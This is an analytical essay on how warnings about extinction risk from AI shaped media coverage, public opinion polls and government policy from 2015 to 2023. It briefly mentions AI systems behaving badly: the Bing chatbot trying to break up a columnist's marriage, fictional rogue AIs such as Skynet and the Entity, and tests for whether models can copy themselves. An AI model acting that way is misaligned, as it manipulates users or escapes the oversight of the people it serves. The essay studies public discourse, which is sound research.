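In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with existential risk, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter. The letter dates from 11 January and had over 70 early signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose founders signed it. More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asking for more research on making AI systems do what people want. It contains no mention of extinction or request for a law, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign it. Signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Oren Etzioni, a research director who called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

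*January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed more than a dozen outlets that had covered the letter, including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired*. Some of the coverage was more dramatic than the letter. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced it as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced on 15 January that he would donate $10 million for the research, which gave the signatories part of what they wanted within four days and without government involvement.

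### Musk's speech to governors and *Slaughterbots*

On 15 July 2017, Musk told state governors at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. He said people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street, and that governments should regulate AI before that happened. As a first step, he suggested that officials learn as much as they could about the technology. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised to hear Musk ask for new ones before anyone knew what they were dealing with.

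The speech made headlines around the world. It stayed in the news a little longer because Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such talk irresponsible and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. No state seems to have passed a binding law on extinction risk in response. The closest any came was an August 2018 resolution in which California's legislature endorsed a list of principles from another Future of Life Institute conference. One principle was that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks from AI, but the resolution imposed no duties.

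In November 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it had made with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In it, a company boss shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. The drones do what their users want, so the film is about people committing murder with new weapons, not about extinction or loss of control. Campaigners showed it at the United Nations in Geneva, where diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons, and it had over two million views on YouTube within weeks. The film did not prompt the talks, which governments had agreed to hold a year earlier. In 2019 the participating governments adopted guiding principles, but no treaty.

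### Fear of losing control in the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, then marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems. The paper's examples were the film *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

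Fast and Horvitz counted an article as expressing a concern if at least one worker had marked that concern in at least one paragraph. They chose this lenient rule after checking how well workers identified paragraphs about military uses of AI. Requiring two workers to agree produced no false identifications but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. Requiring only one caught all the genuine cases, but about a fifth of the accepted paragraphs were not about military uses.

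The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Fast and Horvitz give no exact year for this rise, but they date the sharp growth in AI coverage overall to late 2009. One of their examples of the fear is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research. Horvitz had himself co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI, and its meeting made the front page. The fear was therefore in the news five years before Hawking's interview. The 2014 warnings may have added to it, but annual figures cannot separate their effect from that of progress in the technology, or show whether interest lasted a week or six months.

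The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, and optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. This is some evidence that the fear had spread beyond one newspaper, although Reddit users may have been discussing the same news stories.

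### Science fiction and opinion on autonomous weapons

Critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision, have accused it of using science fiction to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether science fiction could have that effect. In a study they described in Good Authority, a political science publication, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, to bring the films to mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

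Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than everyone else, and even more opposed if they were asked about films first.

As with the climate films, the first of these differences may reflect who chooses to watch. The effect of question order on heavy viewers is better evidence, because the researchers decided who got which order. But heavy viewers were only a small part of the sample, and being reminded of a film during a survey is a much weaker experience than watching it. Young and Carpenter also asked about weapons, not extinction, and films may affect opinions about extinction more.

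In an earlier survey, Carpenter had likewise found that the phrase "killer robots" did not change opinion, though it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign. She concluded that people feared the weapons themselves, not the name. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) agreed that most people opposed the weapons in principle, but found that support rose when a survey presented them as more necessary. If so, arguments about military need may change opinion more than frightening films do.

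### Monmouth University's polls of 2015 and 2023

The Monmouth University Poll interviewed 1,005 American adults in the spring of 2015, four months after Hawking's interview. It asked how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten "the existence of the human race". The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults the question again in late January 2023, with identical wording and answer choices.

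| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

The proportion who were at least somewhat worried rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Monmouth reported margins of error of 3.1 points for the first poll and 5.7 for the second, but only the second figure includes the effect of weighting the sample. If the 2015 figure were adjusted similarly, the margin of error for the difference between the polls would be nearly eight points, so the 11-point rise is probably real.

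It is less clear what caused the rise in worry. In 2023 the question came right after one about whether a federal agency should regulate AI, and after earlier ones about ChatGPT and cheating at school. These questions were not in the 2015 poll and may have made people more uneasy. Two polls eight years apart also cannot show whether worry grew steadily or jumped after ChatGPT's release, two months before the second poll. No poll with this wording predates the 2014 warnings, so their immediate effect is unknown.

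News about AI doesn't seem to explain the rise in worry on its own. Between the two polls, the proportion of adults under 35 who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12 to 45 per cent, the largest increase of any age group. Yet the proportion of this group worried about human existence rose only from 42 to 46 per cent, while among people aged 55 and over it rose from 49 to 61 per cent. These subsamples are small, but in both years people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. Opinions on other dangers hardly changed. The proportion who thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy was 72 per cent in 2015 and 73 per cent in 2023.

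### Why so little legislation followed

Very little of the AI policy that governments produced in these years concerned extinction. In an October 2016 report, the White House accepted the prevailing expert view that machines with general, human-like intelligence were at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. A second report that December dealt with automation and jobs. In 2018 Congress set up a commission on AI and national security. The British government said in its 2021 AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk from highly capable AI with the wrong aims, but it proposed no law on the subject.

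The White House's reasoning suggests that one obstacle was the lack of a dangerous machine to point to. Khatchadourian noted in 2015 that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors, and quoted a leading researcher who was no more worried about AI systems than about overpopulation on Mars. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that awareness of existential risk may come more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. Legislators would have found no such incidents, and the experts disagreed with one another.

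Progress in AI alone did not change this. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, years earlier than many specialists had expected. No government responded by legislating against extinction risk from AI, presumably because winning at Go does not look dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, attracted little notice when he signed the 2015 letter, but his departure from Google in 2023, after millions of people had used ChatGPT, was front-page news.

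Legislators who believed Musk's warnings still had no bill to vote for. Musk had asked for oversight without saying what an overseer should do, and the signatories of the open letter wanted research. If a policy window did open, nobody had a proposal ready, whereas Reagan's officials had been able to rewrite an old directive. But the campaign against autonomous weapons shows that a clear demand is not enough. Campaigners wanted a treaty banning the weapons, and they had a United Nations forum, a mostly supportive public and a popular film. They still failed to get the treaty, because any government that did not want to rule out such weapons could block it.

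Officials may also have been too busy with jobs and weapons to address extinction, though there is no sign that these issues displaced a bill on it. They led mostly to reports, commissions and talks. Jobs and weapons were the dangers that voters recognised, and Hawking and Musk signed another open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. News coverage had a similar emphasis even later, when far more people were discussing extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms reported in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024 into six kinds, and existential risk came fifth.

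The lack of any visibly dangerous system is the best of these explanations because it helps account for the other two. It is hard to draft rules for a machine nobody can describe, and officials usually deal first with dangers they can already see.

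## The open letters and television warnings of spring 2023

The warnings of spring 2023 added to a rise in attention to AI that was already well under way. By early 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared Google searches for the chatbot with searches for Taylor Swift, and concluded on 23 February that public attention to AI seemed much higher than before the chatbot's release. That month Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, described a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer called his article one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. In a Monmouth poll in late January, 55 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI threatening the human race.

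OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute dated its next open letter 22 March. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) reproduces the letter's central demand, for all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The institute's January 2015 letter had asked only for research. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2023* that many signatories of the 2023 letter did not believe AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

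Most newspapers reported the letter around 29 March, the day *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had not signed the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, track every specialised chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. At the White House briefing the next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted the article's prediction that everyone on Earth would die and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed, and she replied that the government was working on a common approach to AI's risks.

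Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had already said that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity, and Fox News had reported the remark, but far more people noticed after he resigned. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, published its statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

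CJR's *Q&A* (2023) explained that the statement has only 22 words because the signatories disagreed about what the threat might look like and how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, did not want to offer "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Most heads of AI companies supported the extinction statement, which made no demand, but would not support the pause letter's definite one. John Kingdon's theory suggests that neither would achieve much until someone in government had their own proposal.

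### What rose in searches and in the news

Google searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly that spring and were falling back towards their earlier average by late 2023, according to an analysis of searches since January 2022 by someone who works in AI governance. The analyst measured searches for each subject in standard deviations, a unit based on how much that subject's own figures usually vary. This makes a rise visible even for a subject that few people look up, but it hides how many people searched. The analyst gave no dated values for the peak or the decline, so the half-life of the increase can't be calculated. It was under about eight months if searches were at least halfway back to average by the end of November, but the analyst's description is too vague to establish that they were.

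Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite both open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The comparison may make 2023 look quieter than it was, because the very large number of searches prompted by the suicide stories lowered earlier values on the index. Also, people who had just heard about the extinction statement may have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or simply "AI" instead. The two findings are still compatible, since searches about extinction could have risen several times over from almost nothing and remained rare.

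Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The number of articles rose from 132 a month before the release to 842 a month after it. That is a little over sixfold, though the paper's abstract describes the rise as tenfold.

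The researchers then used software to label the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI evoked, such as someone giving a warning or something being in danger. The last column below shows the factor by which each label's share of all labels changed between the two periods, so a figure of 1 means the label grew only as fast as coverage in general.

| Kind of language | Uses before | Uses after | Share after ÷ share before |
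|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 3.0 |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 1.9 |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | 1.4 |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 0.9 |
| All labels | 48,972 | 371,183 | – |

The share of warning language tripled after ChatGPT, while the share of catastrophe language did not change significantly. The proportion of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed almost the same, at about 1.9 per cent. Absolute numbers all grew. Articles mentioning AGI rose from 15 before ChatGPT to 100 after it, and uses of warning language rose about 23-fold, so general news readers came across far more of both.

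Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences containing language about danger, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other abuses of particular products. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent. CJR collected some more specific headlines, including one about the "Godfather of AI", as journalists call Hinton, saying that AI could kill humans. But the typical change was that articles reported more people warning about AI, without explaining how it might cause a catastrophe.

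### Warnings, ChatGPT and GPT-4

None of these figures isolates the effect of the warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues compared two half-years, so their results cannot show whether the language changed with ChatGPT in December, Bing in February or the pause letter in March. Their dataset also ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

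More precise dates would help only a little in separating the effect of the warnings from that of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out about two weeks before most newspapers reported the pause letter, and the letter made news on the day Yudkowsky's article appeared. A monthly series puts all three in March. Isolating the effect of the warnings would require a country where people had GPT-4 but did not hear the warnings, and the researchers studied no such country.

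The products also helped cause the warnings. The pause letter named GPT-4 in its demand, and Hinton had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people partly because of what recent models could do. Without GPT-4 there would probably have been no letter that March. Some of the publicity for GPT-4 also came from people saying it was dangerous. Part of the rise in attention was therefore due to the products and the warnings together, and can't be correctly divided between them.

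One partial solution is to look at shares instead of totals, as in the table above. Warning language grew three times as fast as everything else, so a general rise in interest in AI can't fully explain its growth. Mentions of AGI grew at the same rate as everything else. This suggests that the letters and interviews changed the tone of the coverage more than its subject, though articles about exam cheating and fraud also contain warnings.

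Another way to judge the effect of the warnings is to compare 2023 with 2014. Hawking and Musk were at least as famous as the people who spoke out in 2023, and they said much the same about extinction. Their remarks made headlines but led to no comparable run of coverage. The most obvious difference is that in 2023 the audience could try the technology at home. The warnings probably depended on the products for much of their effect, and the products would probably have drawn a great deal of attention anyway. Polls do not settle the matter, because YouGov's April 2023 poll came after the pause letter.

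### Testing one news item at a time

A researcher can avoid some of these difficulties by showing people a single warning and questioning them before and after. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of the subject, did this in April 2023. It recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran seven surveys of 50 people, each with a different article or video. Before seeing it, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They answered the same questions again afterward.

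| Item | Participants with greater awareness of AI as a possible cause | Rise in average estimate, in percentage points | Rise in average concern, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | about 4 | 1.3 |
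| Fox News article on Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article, the most extreme of the seven, raised the estimated chance of extinction most. The White House video, which probably shows Doocy's exchange with Jean-Pierre, raised concern least, but it raised the average estimate about as much as the item from *The Economist*. Hearing the idea laughed at may have made people less anxious about it without making them think it less likely. With 50 participants, though, a few very high answers can raise the average a lot, and the Observatory found signs of this in the Fox results.

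The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets were more persuasive. Over 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, against 55 and 62 per cent in the two Fox surveys. But the items also differed in length, speaker and argument, so trust may not explain the difference. The gap in awareness between *The Economist* and CNN was two people. The gap between *The Economist* and Fox was about 22 percentage points, only slightly larger than the margin of error for comparing two such small groups.

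A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group that answered the questions twice without seeing anything about AI. Participants who were asked what might cause human extinction, watched a video on AI, and were asked again a few minutes later could fairly easily guess what the researchers had in mind, and some may have answered to suit them. The researchers did not question participants again weeks later, so the test does not show whether the extra concern lasted. The Observatory also had an interest in the result, and Otto Barten, who runs it, co-wrote one of the *Time* articles, although his did relatively badly.

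Participants' answers before they were shown anything are in some ways more useful. About 6.9 per cent mentioned AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction in an earlier round in December 2022, compared with 12.3 per cent in April 2023. The Observatory called this growth of 178 per cent, but the correct figure is about 78 per cent. It thought the publicity around ChatGPT might explain the rise, and at least 80 per cent of participants in every April survey knew of the chatbot. The pause letter and the *Time* article had also appeared by then, yet roughly seven in eight participants still did not mention AI when asked what might wipe out humanity.

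### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many researchers and campaigners thought the new attention was harmful. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from what regulation needed to solve. An editorial in *Nature* that month argued that talk of doomsday suited technology companies and got in the way of regulating harms that AI was already causing. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased systems, was worried about money and legislators' time. Nick Clegg made a similar argument on behalf of Meta, which many of these critics wanted to regulate.

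The reasoning is that people and institutions have limited attention, so attention to extinction must come at the expense of something else. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* applied this to subjects outside AI as well, such as pandemics and climate change. It also argued that AI was more likely to kill millions through a flawed system attached to nuclear weapons than through superintelligence. But the limit on attention doesn't show which subject will get less of it. An article about extinction might displace one about football, or lead a reader to ask what else is wrong with AI.

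The analyst who studied Google searches tested this on 14 subjects, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several critics and their organisations. The model was roughly:

searches for a subject = a + b × searches about existential risk + c × searches about AI + other influences

The term for AI in general is needed because a new chatbot might raise every series at once and make it look as if one caused another. If existential risk took attention away from a subject, b would be negative. For ten of the 14 subjects, b was indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, at 0.3, and for the linguist Emily Bender, at 0.4. In her case, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for her. Journalists who reported the warnings probably asked the critics for a response.

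For copyright, b was −0.3. The analyst treated copyright as the only possible exception, but the estimate for AI ethics was also slightly negative, with an uncertainty range of −0.24 to −0.02, which just excludes zero. Searches for both subjects were still higher after the spring than in the months before it. The model assumes that nothing else pushed searches for existential risk and another subject up or down together, which the analyst admitted was unrealistic. The evidence is weak, but the people who asserted the trade-off had mostly offered none.

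Funding did not obviously move away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these figures rule out only a sudden collapse in funding.

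*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Two recruited Americans, and the other recruited both Americans and Britons. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

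The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Relative to the length of the scale, these effects are smaller than those the Observatory reported. The questions differed and five headlines have less influence than a whole article, but using a control group also tends to reduce the measured effect in studies of this kind. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. The increase in the third was smaller and could have been due to chance.

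In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). They repeated the measurement with 4,800 people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The reported figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that sample, so any effect is small.

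In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that people do not stop caring about bias or lost jobs after reading about extinction. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants rated each harm separately and could worry more about all of them, whereas an editor with one front page or a senator with one afternoon has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

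In 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, still argued that debates about AI give too much room to extreme optimists and pessimists. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp said they took long-term risks seriously too, but thought that arguments about superintelligence weakened efforts to govern AI. In news coverage, at least, there is little sign that such arguments have crowded out other risks. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common kind of risk in the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024.

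### Whether it was a funded panic

Weiss-Blatt made a different charge in Techdirt at the end of 2023, describing the alarm as a panic that wealthy donors had paid for. By her figures, over 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She put Musk's share of the Future of Life Institute's funds at nearly 90 per cent. Effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on the field of existential risk from AI. Journalists then competed to publish the most frightening story, and *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June. Campaigners used the publicity to get invitations from legislators.

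Parts of this are well founded. Campaign groups organised both letters, had staff and money to promote them, and gave the second to the *New York Times*. But the figure for Musk is doubtful. In her sequel, Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt reported that the institute had turned a gift of cryptocurrency into $665 million, which is hard to reconcile with near-total dependence on Musk. The half-billion dollars also funded a whole field over nine years, so it overstates the cost of one spring's publicity campaign.

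Organised groups promote most public issues, as one would expect from Thomas Birkland's account of agenda-setting, and the freeze movement used *The Day After* in the same way. The more important question is whether the money produced the alarm. Monmouth's poll predates both letters, Roose's conversation with Bing frightened readers without help from a foundation, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to give his warning. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the complaint in *Nature* that talk of doomsday serves technology companies, since the campaigners Weiss-Blatt describes wanted governments to restrict those companies severely.

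Weiss-Blatt also claimed that the movement had taken over media coverage of AI, but article counts do not support this. AGI appeared in about one article in fifty, both before and after ChatGPT. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023 and found more nuanced and critical reporting than earlier accounts had assumed. The word "panic" fits some headlines and opinion columns better than it fits the public, which rarely searched for "AI extinction" and thought lost jobs and misinformation more likely than extinction.

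Who paid for a warning does not settle whether it is true. *Nature*'s editors had called for serious discussion of actual risks instead of fearmongering, and *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that standard, critics would have to show that extinction is extremely unlikely, not just call it speculative. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, calculated that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, at $5,000 each. Whether donors wasted the money depends on how likely extinction is and whether their grants reduced that likelihood, and neither Pinker's calculation nor the open letters include an estimate of either.

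## From public alarm to government action, June to November 2023

The people who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 did not ask governments for any specific action. But over the next six months, officials in London, Brussels and Washington adopted the statement's language, and by early November Britain and the United States had both announced institutes to test AI models. Officials had begun much of this work before the statement, so the timing alone does not show that the warnings caused it.

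### How officials used the statement

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a week before the statement was published. His office listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed this as a sign that politicians were finally thinking about more than climate change. After the statement, Sunak told broadcasters that people would be concerned by such reports and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

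On 5 June the press reported a more specific warning from Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on a government taskforce on AI models. He had told TalkTV that within two years AI might be capable of things that would "kill many humans". He was talking about people using AI to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, and he did not predict extinction. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) mentioned weapons in its headline. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* did not, and it opened by suggesting that society might have just two years to save the world. IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* noted that Clifford later said headlines based on the interview did not reflect his views. A researcher counting articles about extinction would probably still include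 many of these reports.

Two days later, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. The Clifford story probably did not prompt the announcement, since governments rarely arrange a summit in two days.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole statement to the European Parliament on 13 September. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she then described a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide AI responsibly. For legislation, she pointed to the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. She also called for an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the IPCC, the body that summarises climate science for governments. Finally, she offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers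 to train their models, an odd response to a warning of extinction, though she presented it as a way of guiding innovation.

Sunak quoted the same sentence, but hedged it carefully, in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, and placed the loss of control over a superintelligent system among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then told people that they need not lose sleep over it.

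The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) repeated the warning but left out the reassurance. It also presented the risks as equally large, when the signatories had said only that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The campaigners had already made the same change in the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

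On 1 November, as Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park, Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, used a speech at the American embassy in London to argue for a broader meaning of "existential". In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI could endanger humanity's existence, but she also described an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about a father in prison because facial-recognition software misidentified him. She argued that AI safety had to cover all of these dangers.

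Harris did not mention AI escaping human control, so both dangers to humanity in her speech involved people misusing it. Her wider definition of "existential" also made the word less useful, because it no longer distinguished the end of the species from a personal disaster. But the definition made political sense. Labour and civil-rights groups allied with her party had been pressing the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing, and she could answer them without denying the larger danger. RNZ (2023) reported that British officials denied being worried by the competing announcements, although one would have preferred it "if guests didn't leave early".

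### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. If Biden had not already been concerned about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark appears well down in *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), a report mostly about the order's contents and the months of meetings behind it.

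The film might have caused the order, strengthened a worry that Biden already had, or just given his aide a good story to tell once the order was ready. The dates are the best evidence against the film having caused the order.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March or April | Biden gets a demonstration of AI in the Oval Office |
| May | Biden and Harris meet the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |
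| 20 June | Biden meets eight AI experts in San Francisco |
| 12 July | *Dead Reckoning* opens |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments, and the White House says it is developing an executive order |
| 26 October | Biden and his aides review the final order |
| 30 October | Biden signs it |

*The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) reports that Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office in March. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) dates what seems to be the same demonstration to April, and reports that Biden saw how ChatGPT worked, along with fake videos of himself and a fake picture of his dog. On 20 June, *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023) reported that the office of Biden's chief of staff was preparing federal actions and that senior officials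 were meeting about AI two or three times a week. The administration already wanted commitments from the AI companies.

Those commitments came nine days after the film opened. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials had already consulted twenty other governments about them, so the consultations probably started before the film's release. The document also mentions that an executive order was in development.

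Hagy and Jones (2023) acknowledge in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the exact date of the screening is unknown. Presidents sometimes see films early. Reagan saw *The Day After* almost six weeks early, but even a similar head start would put Biden's screening around the beginning of June, after the demonstration and the meeting with the companies.

More plausibly, the film strengthened an existing worry. Reed, who was there, said something close to this, but he gave no example of anything Biden did differently as a result. Boak and O'Brien connect other experiences to particular parts of the order, but nobody has connected a provision to the film. Fake images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling material made by AI, and after learning about voice cloning he wanted to protect older people from callers who imitate their relatives.

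If the film influenced any requirement, it was most likely the duty to share safety test results, since a test might detect a rogue AI. However, the companies had already promised in July to test their systems before release and to share information about risks with governments. The full text of their commitments also covered tests of whether a model could copy itself. There is also no record of Biden questioning his officials about the film, as Reagan did after *WarGames*.

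Reed also had a reason to tell the story, because he was giving an interview about a new policy and an anecdote about a Tom Cruise film is more entertaining than an account of the Defense Production Act. The anecdote may be true without explaining much about why Biden acted. Another aide told Landers and Barr that Barack Obama had helped to draft the policy and had met AI executives and congressional leaders. A White House official added that Obama and Biden had discussed AI over lunch in June. The film probably added a little to Biden's unease, but the evidence for this is one aide's word, and there is no sign that the film changed the order.

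### How the headlines changed Reed's remark

Reed had said that Biden was worried and that the film gave him more to worry about. Some outlets reported it that way. GameSpot wrote that the *Mission Impossible* film had "increased" the president's worries, and said only that the screening came before the order.

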